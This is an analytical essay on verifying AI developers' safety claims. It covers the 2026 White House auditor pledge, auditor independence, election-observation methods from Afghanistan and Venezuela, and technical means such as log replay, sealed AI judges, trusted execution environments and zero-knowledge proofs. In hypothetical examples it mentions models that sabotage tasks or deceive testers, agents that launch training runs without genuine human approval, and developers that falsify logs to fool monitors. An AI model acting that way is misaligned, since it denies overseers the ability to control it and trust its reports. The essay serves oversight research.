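While critics argued about METR, the White House asked the companies to find their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the accord has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised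 to set up internal controls, bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results.

In early December the government's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. Each company agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, each is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

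The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, although the statement does not say so. The statement gives no qualifications for auditors and no rule on conflicts of interest. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that it also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor who started on 31 December would have only a month before the board committee was due to meet, and might have little to report by then. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

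Seven technology companies made a similar promise to the White House about outside oversight in 2023, and it had similar gaps. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that it did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two developers could keep the pledge through assessments of vastly different rigour. An audit firm might agree to a narrow scope or audit controls that it had helped to design. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the warning is right, because an audit in name only would satisfy the text of the pledge.

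Letting developers choose their auditors makes the problem worse even if most auditors are honest. Suppose one firm in ten would overlook a given weakness. A developer that had to accept the first firm it approached would have a 10% chance of getting a lenient one. If it could quietly sound out ten firms and hire the most lenient, the chance would be 65%.

### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues proposed several safeguards for auditors' independence, each of which works on a different incentive. The simplest is mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. Disclosure lets the audience discount a report and discourages embarrassing arrangements, though it doesn't remove the auditor's temptations. METR disclosed its social ties, and critics then used the disclosure against it. This is a problem for anyone who wants evaluators to be candid, because a less honest group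 with the same ties would have attracted less criticism. Requiring all evaluators to disclose their ties would remove that disadvantage.

Disclosure also depends on asking the right questions. The AI Evaluator Forum has a detailed independence standard, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) described a hypothetical founder of an AI company who leaves to start an evaluator and gives his shares to his sister, who stays at the company. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argued that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, that its rules on family and friends are weak, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

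A cooling-off period would deal with the job offer by barring people, for a fixed time after they leave an auditor, from working for a company they audited. The brother could not start work for, say, two years, so the offer would be worth much less to him while he was writing his report. Brundage and colleagues want the rule to apply in both directions. Stopping recent employees from auditing their old company also reduces the temptation to protect former colleagues or defend their own past work.

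A waiting period for former employees can leave evaluators with outdated expertise. AI methods change so quickly that someone who left a developer two years ago may no longer know how it trains its models. A narrower rule would limit this loss by letting a former Anthropic employee evaluate OpenAI immediately but not Anthropic. That would address worries about favouritism, but OpenAI might complain that the evaluator was hostile.

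### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to please it, even if nobody mentions it. Brundage and colleagues urged research into other ways of paying auditors. For example, every developer could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee from it. The developers would still bear the cost, but none of them could reward a lenient auditor or drop a strict one.

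There is good evidence for this remedy from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Pollution from a chimney is also much easier to remeasure than the goals of an AI model.

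A common fund would not make much difference to METR, which already takes no fees from the leading developers but depends on them for access. Bak-Coleman made the same objection to AEF-1, which cannot stop a developer from using future invitations to influence a current evaluation. An evaluator would be free of this pressure only if the developer had no say over whether it was invited back, for instance because a law or a long contract guaranteed access.

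Anthropic has adopted part of the payment principle. It wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and it listed independence among its criteria for choosing them. But Anthropic wrote those criteria and selects the evaluators itself. It has chosen METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

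Accreditation would take away some of that choice. An accrediting body checks a firm's competence and independence before the firm may call itself an auditor, and can withdraw its approval later. A one-off evaluator might accept a bribe and disappear, but an accredited firm that took one would risk all its future work. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with several tiers and special endorsements for particular skills. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop for the friendliest auditor.

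Accreditors need standards to test against, and developing them may be the hardest part for AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thought that talk of "auditing" was premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Accountants can check a balance sheet against rules that their profession has debated for generations, but a certificate in detecting scheming AI models would, for now, mostly show that its holder had followed a procedure. Accreditation could start sooner in areas such as data security, where auditors have more experience. Desai described a new service from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC, which combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests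 of AI agents.

Somebody also has to check that accredited firms keep up their standards. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron discredited its accountants. The board inspects audit firms' work and can bar them from auditing listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards would need final approval from the government.

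Such a body changes an auditor's estimate of the chance of being caught. If it re-examined one audit in ten and always recognised a whitewash, a developer's favour would tempt an auditor only if it were worth more than a tenth of the auditor's accreditation. If it recognised only half of all whitewashes, that threshold would fall to a twentieth. Re-examination would require the confidential evidence behind the report, so developers would have to show their secrets to another group of people.

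Election observation has never had such a body, and governments would probably disagree about who should run it. The same problem would arise with AI, because the Chinese government would trust an auditor less if the American government had approved it.

### One neutral monitor or one from each side

Certifying a monitor as neutral therefore means that the parties have to trust the certifier instead of the monitor. Party agents avoid this problem because each side appoints its own, so no agent has to be neutral.

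Partisanship among the election observers in Azerbaijan was not balanced. The government could invite organisations that were sure to praise the election, and the opposition had no equal power to invite its own. The observers also didn't share the same evidence, because the OSCE and the CIS each decided what to look at, whereas party agents watch the same count in the same room. Balanced partisanship needs equal rights of appointment and shared evidence, because otherwise the stronger side can use it to add observers who favour that side.

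Using monitors from rival companies also works much better when the monitors agree. If OpenAI's monitor reports a violation at Anthropic and Anthropic's own monitor denies it, the public learns little. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that OpenAI's monitor would report a violation whether or not one occurred, and a 50% chance that Anthropic's would deny it either way. In the Bayesian model, the two reports together raise someone's confidence that a violation occurred from 50% to only 61%. The American Federal Election Commission can similarly deadlock when the parties disagree, because no more than three of its six members may belong to one party and it needs four votes to act.

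Commercial arbitration often combines the two approaches. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to preside. For AI, the third evaluator could come from an accredited list, from which each developer could strike a few names. Certification would then only have to keep incompetent or obviously compromised firms off the list, which is easier than proving to everybody that one organisation is neutral. If the public fully trusted the third evaluator in the example above, and it confirmed the violation, the public's belief that the violation occurred would rise from 61% to 97%.

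People who cannot appoint a monitor of their own, such as voters and the businesses that buy AI systems, would still depend mostly on the third evaluator. They have the strongest interest in accreditation and in fees that the developer does not control. Rival developers need these protections less if they can send someone they trust.

The December pledge provides for neither approach. No body certifies the auditors, and if each company hires its own, its competitors don't get to appoint one. The six companies could fix the second problem without a new agency or law. The other signatories could choose a second auditor for each company, and both auditors would receive the same evidence.

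## Results that a distrustful party can recheck

With accredited auditors and rival evaluators, an audience still has to take somebody's word. A monitor can avoid this by publishing its evidence so that any party can recompute the result. Elections suit this approach because a result is a sum of counts from thousands of places. The Carter Center's *Summary of Election Obligations and Standards for Electoral Transparency* lists the standards that make rechecking possible: officials should post results at the counting station, give copies of the results forms to party agents and observers, and preserve the ballots for later review. A party that gathers enough of the forms can add up the counts itself.

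### Parallel vote tabulation

Gathering the forms from every station takes a huge organisation, so observers often use a parallel vote tabulation, or quick count, which relies on a sample of stations (Pran 2025, *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation*). The National Democratic Institute (NDI) trains citizen groups to run these counts. In NDI's procedure, observers watch the voting and the count, record key facts on a standard form and report to a central data centre.

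A quick count is more reliable than an exit poll because it does not depend on what voters say. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* points out that people are tempted to misreport how they voted, whereas quick-count observers copy down official counts.

Suppose observers report from 1,000 randomly chosen stations of equal size, and a candidate's vote share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across stations. The standard error of the average is 20/√1,000, or 0.63 points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±1.2 points. If the candidate averages 52% in the sample and officials announce 48%, the gap is more than six standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion samples.

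The precision depends much more on the number of stations than on the number of voters. With 400 voters at each station, the sample covers 400,000 people. If observers had picked those people individually from the whole country, the margin would be about ±0.15 points. But neighbours tend to vote alike, so the four-hundredth voter at a station adds little information.

NDI's *Collecting and Analyzing Quick Count/PVT Data* warns that missing reports shrink the sample, which widens the margin of error. This effect is small here, since losing 200 of the 1,000 reports would widen the margin only to ±1.4 points. Missing reports do more harm if the missing stations differ from the others. If the candidate's share is 10 points higher at the 200 missing stations than at the others, the estimate will be 2 points too low, and the margin of error will not include this error.

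Citizen groups have used the method widely. According to NDI's *PVT Infographic*, the institute helped with more than 180 tabulations in over 46 countries in the 25 years after it began this work in 1988. In Haiti in 1990, a tabulation replaced the official count, which was badly delayed and left out about a quarter of the votes. The United Nations and the Organization of American States had sampled only 1% of the votes to find out whether the election needed a second round, according to the ACE Project.

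A parallel vote tabulation estimates the vote as polling stations counted it. It can expose officials who change the total afterwards, but if someone stuffed the ballot boxes before the count, the estimate will include the stuffed ballots. It also cannot determine the winner of a very close race. The audience still has to trust the group that chose the sample and collected the reports, unless a rival runs a second tabulation.

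### Photographed forms in Afghanistan

Comparing each polling station's posted results form with its official result gives more direct evidence of tampering than an estimate does. In Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010, officials posted one copy of each station's form outside the polling centre and sent another to a provincial centre, where the votes were added up. The ballots stayed behind, so someone could falsify a station's result by changing only the form on its way to the provincial centre.

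For *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) had staff visit polling stations the morning after the election and photograph the posted vote-count forms. They compared the photographs with the figures that the election commission put on its website about a month later. The two should have been identical, but they differed at 78% of the 346 stations for which Callen and Long had both. One posted form recorded votes for several candidates, while the version that reached Kabul recorded none.

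The 78% comes only from provincial capitals that were safe enough for the researchers' staff, so it is not a national estimate. The form was also missing at many stations. If cheats tore down the forms where they planned to add votes, the true figure for the places studied would be higher.

Callen and Long also tested experimentally whether the prospect of a recheck deters fraud. On election day, their staff delivered letters to the managers of 238 polling centres, chosen at random from 471, announcing that researchers would photograph the forms the next day. Damage to election materials by candidates' representatives fell from 18.9% to 8.1%. The average vote for politically powerful candidates fell by about a quarter, from roughly 21 to 15 per station. Fraud did not appear to move to nearby centres, whereas some of it had in Ghana. A letter to another centre within a kilometre was associated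 with a further drop of about seven votes.

The managers only had to expect that someone would compare two numbers, which anyone with a camera could have done, so they did not need to think the researchers were neutral.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024 was a harder case because the government refused to publish the figures outsiders needed for a comparison. The electoral council announced that the incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, had beaten Edmundo González by 51% to 44%, but it gave no results by polling station. It blamed a cyberattack, then cancelled three audits, including one that could have shown whether the attack took place. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) said that announcing a result without any such details was unprecedented in contemporary democratic elections.

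*On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (Kronick, 2024) describes the paper trail that the voting machines had already produced. Each voter chose a candidate on a touchscreen, checked a printed receipt and put it in a ballot box. After the last vote, the machine printed a tally sheet before sending its results to the council, and party agents were entitled to a copy. Officials then had to pick about half of the boxes on the spot and count the receipts by hand in front of the agents. González's campaign collected its agents' copies of the tally sheets and posted scans online, with a spreadsheet of the numbers.

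The scans covered 81.7% of the polling stations and gave González 67% of the vote and Maduro 30%. Since they came from one of the contestants, outsiders had to check several things:

- To check the addition, Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024), in *AP review*, decoded the square barcodes on almost 24,000 sheets. They counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro, but could not verify that the sheets were genuine.
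- To check the spreadsheet, observers from the Carter Center compared it with the photographs for 100 randomly chosen stations and found no discrepancies, according to The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025). A perfect score on 100 stations implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of the entries were wrong.
- To check for forgery, the Carter Center examined original sheets and found the council's security paper, signatures and digital codes. The UN panel found all the expected security features on a small sample, though it did not review the vote totals.

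The missing sheets could not have changed the winner. The stations without sheets had 3,576,544 registered voters, and González was ahead by 3,915,001 votes. Even if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would have won by 50.2% to 47.8%. This calculation needs a full list of stations and their registered voters, which the council had given to the parties and observers before the election, but it doesn't assume that the available sheets were a random sample.

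Kronick's best argument that the sheets were genuine is that she found no credible example of Maduro's agents publishing one that differed. The agents were entitled to copies from the same machines and had a strong motive to publish any discrepancy. The opposition campaign could have rigged the machines to print false totals, but the hand counts would have exposed that. A Venezuelan journalist told Kronick that officials probably opened closer to 30% of the boxes than the required half. Even at 30%, someone who rigged 20 machines without knowing which boxes officials would open would have had less than a 0.1% chance of escaping every hand count.

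Venezuela let local officials choose which boxes to count by hand because of its experience in a 2004 referendum. The electoral council had chosen 1% of the boxes that time, and the sample turned out not to be random. A second count three days later did not settle the dispute, because nobody could prove that the receipts had been kept secure in the meantime.

The improved system produced evidence for Maduro's 1.5-point win in 2013, after his opponent alleged fraud. The council extended the hand count to every box, and the receipts matched the machines' totals almost perfectly. Foreign governments largely accepted the result, but Maduro's opponent did not.

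Venezuela's supreme court also reviewed the 2024 election, at Maduro's request, and confirmed his victory. It published no method and excluded the opposition's agents, so outsiders could not recheck its review.

Proof of the result did not put González in office. *How Maduro Stole Venezuela's Vote* (Corrales and Kronick, 2025) attributed Maduro's survival to the military's loyalty. Maduro lost power only when the United States intervened in January 2026. He was in a New York jail that July, when *From the 2024 election fraud to a new negotiation* (Singer, 2026) reported that talks on new elections were about to begin. The council had not published detailed results by then, according to *A dos años del 28J* (Runrun.es, 2026).

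### Risk-limiting audits

Recounting every ballot is slow and expensive, so a risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn ballots until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If the evidence never gets that strong, the audit becomes a full hand count. The risk limit, α, is the highest chance of confirming a wrong result that the auditors will accept.

In a method called BRAVO, whose steps *RAIRE* (2019) sets out, the auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. Let s be the winner's reported share in a race between two candidates. For each ballot they draw, the auditors update the score as follows:

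```
ballot for the reported winner:  multiply the score by 2s
ballot for the reported loser:   multiply the score by 2(1 - s)
stop and confirm the result when the score reaches 1/α
```

If the winner's reported share is 60% and the risk limit is 5%, each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.2, each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8, and the auditors can stop once the score reaches 20. After six ballots for the winner and four for the loser, the score is only 1.22. After 90 for the winner and 60 for the loser, it is about 20.5.

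The rule limits the risk for the same reason that a gambler cannot reliably get rich on fair bets. If the race was really a tie, the next ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8, so the score stays the same on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the announced winner actually lost, the score falls on average, so the auditors have at most a 5% chance of confirming the wrong candidate.

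When the reported shares are right, the average number of ballots is roughly 2ln(1/α)/m², where m is the winner's margin as a fraction of the vote, according to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018). At a 5% risk limit this gives:

| Winner's margin | Ballots needed on average |
|---|---|
| 20 points (60% to 40%) | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |

The amount of checking needed hardly depends on the number of voters, so a landslide in a large country needs about as much as one in a large city. An individual audit can require much more checking than these averages.

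BRAVO can also count more ballots than necessary when the reported winner is correct but the reported margin is wrong. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of a candidate who reportedly won 70% of 50,000 votes but really won 60%. BRAVO would probably end in a full count, because the true share is statistically slightly closer to a tie than to the reported figure. This may be useful if the parties want to know why the report was so far off.

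A losing party can accept such an audit without trusting the voting machines, but it does have to trust the paper ballots and the random draw that selects which ones to check. Colorado officials roll ten-sided dice in public to determine which ballots the auditors pull.

*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006), by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST, the American standards agency, states the underlying principle. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. The software can still fail or be altered by an attacker, but evidence outside it must be able to reveal the damage. Venezuela's machines met this condition because voters checked their receipts and officials counted the receipts by hand.

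A distrustful party cannot recheck an AI monitor's verdict if that verdict is the only evidence of a developer's good conduct. The developer could make rechecking possible by keeping the records that the monitor read and letting a person or a rival's software judge a random sample of them again.

### Replaying an AI developer's logs

Two rival developers could apply the same principle to each other's logs. Suppose each company records every run of its models, including the input, the output, the model version and the random numbers the software used. At the end of the week, each company publishes a hash commitment to its log. The two companies then generate a random number together and use it to select 300 entries. An inspector from the other company reruns those entries and compares the outputs with the log.

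The developer must commit to the log before it learns which entries are in the sample. Otherwise, it could correct those 300 entries and falsify the rest. If it chose the sample alone, its rival could make the same complaint that Venezuela's opposition made in 2004.

As in the test with 300 sabotage scenarios, if 1% of the entries are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The length of the log barely affects these odds, so for a log of a million similar entries, the replay would take about 0.03% of the original computing. If a developer falsified only one entry in a thousand, the same chance of catching it would require about 3,000 checks.

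An inspector can check training in a similar way, by taking a saved copy of the model, repeating the next stretch of training on the recorded data and comparing the result with the next saved copy. Either kind of replay lets the inspector use a rival's model, and replaying training also exposes the data. Rival states would probably insist on running the replays in a data centre that both sides guard.

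Random replay works best against cheating spread over many entries, such as when a developer routinely understates the size of its training runs. Like any sampling of logs, it would probably miss a single terrible event.

### What replay cannot check

A developer can defeat replay by leaving its worst conduct out of the log. The commitment proves that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that it was complete. Outsiders could put a limit on what Venezuela's missing sheets might contain because they had a list of all the stations. For AI, compute accounting could serve the same purpose by showing how much of the developer's computing the log leaves unexplained.

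Rechecking is also difficult because AI models do not always give the same output twice, even when they are set to pick the most likely next word every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the answer. With three significant digits, for example, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds each 0.4 away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A chip may add in a different order when it is handling more requests at once. The tiny difference that results can change one word, and every later word may change with it.

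Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software to add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Developers could therefore make most runs repeatable, but they would have to use the slower software before the inspection, since an inspector cannot make a run repeatable after it has been logged.

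Allowing some mismatches would avoid that problem but make cheating harder to detect. Suppose 2% of honest entries fail to reproduce. An inspector who checks 300 entries should expect six mismatches from an honest developer and about nine from one that falsified 1% of its log. Chance could easily produce that difference. The inspector would need about 2,700 checks to tell the two developers apart with 95% reliability.

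Claims that depend on judgement are the hardest to recheck. A ballot nearly always has one clear meaning, but two competent people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether a model was being deceptive. Suppose a developer claims that its model deceives people in fewer than 5% of test conversations, and two evaluators each grade the same 300. The result supports the claim only if fewer than 15 are deceptive. If the evaluators disagree about 10% of the conversations, those 30 could determine whether it does. Publishing the conversations would let others see what the dispute was about, but recomputing the results would not settle it.

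Perplexity, the measure that Altman and Brockman suggested for limits on AI, is easy to recheck because anyone with the same model and the same text should get almost exactly the same score. But, as Kaplan stressed, it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Negotiators may have to choose between a score that everyone can check and a judgement that is closer to what worries them.

### Repeating a test with other evaluators

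When a claim depends on judgement, the closest thing to a recount is for other evaluators to repeat the whole test. Government institutes from several countries tried this in November 2024, in the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Using a downloadable model removed one source of suspicion, because the developer could not give one institute a safer version than the others received.

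In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model was at least as well aligned as its own models. This praise is credible by the reasoning about biased monitors, since Anthropic gained nothing by it. But each company used its own tests, so the exercise gave second opinions on the models without showing whether either company's earlier results could be reproduced.

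METR came closer to recalculating a result at Anthropic, where its figure for the acceleration of research almost matched the company's private estimate. This makes a simple arithmetic error less likely. But the underlying data came from Anthropic, so the match cannot rule out errors in that data, and a third evaluator could not repeat the calculation from the redacted report.

Evaluators who repeat a test also need to agree beforehand how far apart their results may be. Suppose a model sabotages 3% of its tasks and two evaluators each give it 300 tasks. Each should see about nine acts of sabotage, but one could see five and the other 13 by chance. A developer would be tempted to publicise the five and accuse the second evaluator of bias. If the parties had already agreed on an allowable gap, they would know that these results did not conflict.

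Repeating the same scenarios can expose an evaluator who misreported the outcome, but every evaluator who uses them will miss any problem they can't reveal. So some evaluators should design their own tests of the same claim. But each of them needs access to the model and perhaps to confidential records, so every additional check gives more people a chance to leak the developer's secrets.

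## Sealed AI judges that see secrets and report only a verdict

People cannot forget secrets on request. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an OpenAI engineer to use what they read in Anthropic's training records, but the engineer may not know which of their later ideas came from those records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions physically isolating human auditors who volunteer for it, but few evaluators are likely to accept this.

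An AI judge can be made to forget what it has seen more easily than a human can. Reading a document does not change an AI model's parameters, which its developer fixed during training. The model holds the document only in the computer's temporary memory, and once the operator clears that memory, the next run starts from the same point as the last. Unlike an ordinary testing program, an AI judge could also devise new tests as it went along. Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated one to four years.

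Besides clearing the memory, the parties need to control everything that leaves the machine, because the computer could first save a copy of the document or send it somewhere.

### One question and a few permitted answers

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Before anyone submits data, the parties agree on the model, the prompt, the input format and the permitted outputs. Each party then sends its private data into the sealed environment. The model returns one of the permitted outputs, and the environment resets.

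Their simplest example is two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree to use Gemma, an open Google model, with a prompt telling it to answer "first" if the first person's number is bigger and "second" otherwise. Each input must be a 32-bit whole number, so neither person can slip in extra instructions, and the system blocks any output except those two words. If the first person has $3 million and the second has $5 million, both see "second" and nothing else.

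The model is useful when nobody can write the question as a formula. Comparing two numbers doesn't require AI, and cryptographers have had a way to do it privately since 1982. In another of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data in a way that would endanger customers if someone broke in. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only "yes" or "no". A human inspector doing the same job would also learn how the company's systems work.

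The arrangement fails if the environment keeps anything between runs, if information can leave by another route or if the model is bad at the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagined an extreme version in which a chip can run only one open model. The parties X-ray the chip, compare it with the blueprints and put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The chip's memory empties when they switch off the power.

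### A compliance case

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agree that AI agents may start no more than 5% of each company's training runs without genuine human approval. Anthropic had 2,000 runs this quarter, so its limit is 100. A simple program could count the approval forms but could not determine whether the managers who signed them had considered the plans. The evidence for that is in messages and meeting notes that Anthropic would not show a competitor.

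The companies choose an open model and write a prompt that defines genuine approval. The judge reads the records and sorts the runs into approved, unapproved and unclear. Ordinary code then counts them and releases one of three verdicts:

- "Over limit" if more than 100 runs are clearly unapproved.
- "Within limit" if the unapproved and unclear runs together number 100 or fewer.
- "Cannot tell" in all other cases.

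If the judge finds 60 unapproved runs and 70 unclear ones, the true number could be from 60 to 130, so the verdict is "cannot tell". Anthropic can then add records and ask the judge to check again. If the records show that a human approved 30 of the unclear runs, the maximum falls to 100 and the verdict becomes "within limit". OpenAI never learns any of these numbers.

The "cannot tell" option lets the judge avoid guessing, but it also gives a company over the limit a reason to keep bad records. The agreement could discourage this by allowing a human inspection after two "cannot tell" verdicts in a row.

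Ordinary code should do the counting. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to check solutions to about 1,000 small puzzles in which connected points must have different colours. When the model called a solution correct, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the correct solutions. It was better at writing a program to check them. Models in late 2026 are far more capable, but a short program would still cost less to run and would make no mistakes.

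Anthropic could also give the judge doctored messages. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system designed to prevent a similar trick in audits of private AI models. Arc issues a short cryptographic receipt when a model is trained and extends it when the model makes a prediction. A later audit accepts only data that match the receipt. If Anthropic had to commit to its messages in this way every week, it could not rewrite them after learning what the judge would ask, although it could still write misleading ones in the first place.

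### Trusted execution environments

OpenAI also needs to know that Anthropic's computer is really running the agreed judge. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, tells outsiders which software it is running:

1. The chip calculates fingerprints of the software as it loads.
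2. It signs the fingerprints with a secret key that is designed never to leave the chip.
3. OpenAI checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key, then compares the fingerprints with those of the code it has already inspected.
4. If they match, each company encrypts its data so that only the sealed environment can read it, and sends it in.

The inspected code releases only the verdict and then erases everything. If someone had added a line that saved a copy, the fingerprint would be different. Before anyone gives the machine a secret, OpenAI can therefore check that the machine will erase it.

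*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for safety tests that hides the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. The system publishes the score along with fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers can later get an attestation that the model answering them is the one that was tested, so a developer cannot submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one.

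The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on similar unsealed processors and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the kind that usually runs AI. Sealing roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the gap came from using a slower type of processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on sealed graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

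Sealed graphics chips already exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. But Shumailov and colleagues warned that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips protect data in their own memory less well than ordinary processors do. The chips also don't guarantee that all data is erased between runs, so operators may have to turn the machines off and on again.

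### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it does not require anyone to trust a chip. Anthropic would run the agreed judge on its own computers and send OpenAI the verdict, with a proof that the agreed judge produced that verdict from the records Anthropic had committed to. The records would never leave Anthropic, so nobody would have to erase anything.

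These proofs turn a calculation into equations and test them at random points. Suppose Anthropic claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 4x + 2 for every x. The right answer is x² + 3x + 2, and the two expressions agree only when x is 0. If OpenAI picks x at random from two billion numbers, a single check will almost certainly expose the error.

An AI model performs billions of multiplications, but the work of checking them grows much more slowly than the work of doing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common method, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Anthropic must commit to its intermediate numbers before it learns the random questions, so it cannot adjust them to fit. It also mixes random values into its answers to hide the numbers.

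The proof shows that the model gave the verdict "within limit", but not that the verdict is right. It also works best when one party holds all the secrets. If OpenAI wanted to add confidential test questions, Anthropic would have to see them to run the model. A trusted execution environment can keep both sides' data hidden.

### What a proof costs

In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a model's output took about 500,000 times as much computing as producing it. The system they used, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In that time, the same chip could normally generate about 540,000 tokens with that model, at 668 tokens per second.

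The calculation counts each proof as covering one token, which is reasonable for a long reply if every new token needs its own proof. On the same basis, *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. But according to Xia and colleagues, the 803-second proof covered a 2,048-token prompt, or 0.39 seconds per token, which would make the ratio only about 260. That is too low, because chips read prompts much faster than they write replies. Still, a judge reads long files and gives a very short answer, so 500,000 probably overstates the overhead of its proofs, even then.

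Newer systems prove a whole reply at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported in November that a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation. One graphics chip took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving that a judge had read 2,000 files of this length would take one chip about 51 hours and cost about $128, which any leading developer could afford.

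Sable's proofs reveal some information about the intermediate numbers, so they are not zero-knowledge and could leak parts of Anthropic's messages. They also apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in normal AI arithmetic can vary from run to run. On one standard text, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. The companies would have to test the whole-number version and adopt it as their judge.

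Anthropic has built a prover, FlashProve, that hides a model's parameters. According to Solberg, it processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip for a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof confirms only one token of output, which might be enough for a one-word verdict but not for the reasoning behind it. Anthropic has a machine-checked proof that the method is secure, but it has only tested the software that implements it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of complete replies, and its tests included a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters.

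These results make *Beyond Training* (2026) partly out of date. In September, it rated such proofs as still needing research and found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered them. Proving how a developer trained a model still takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of retraining takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself.

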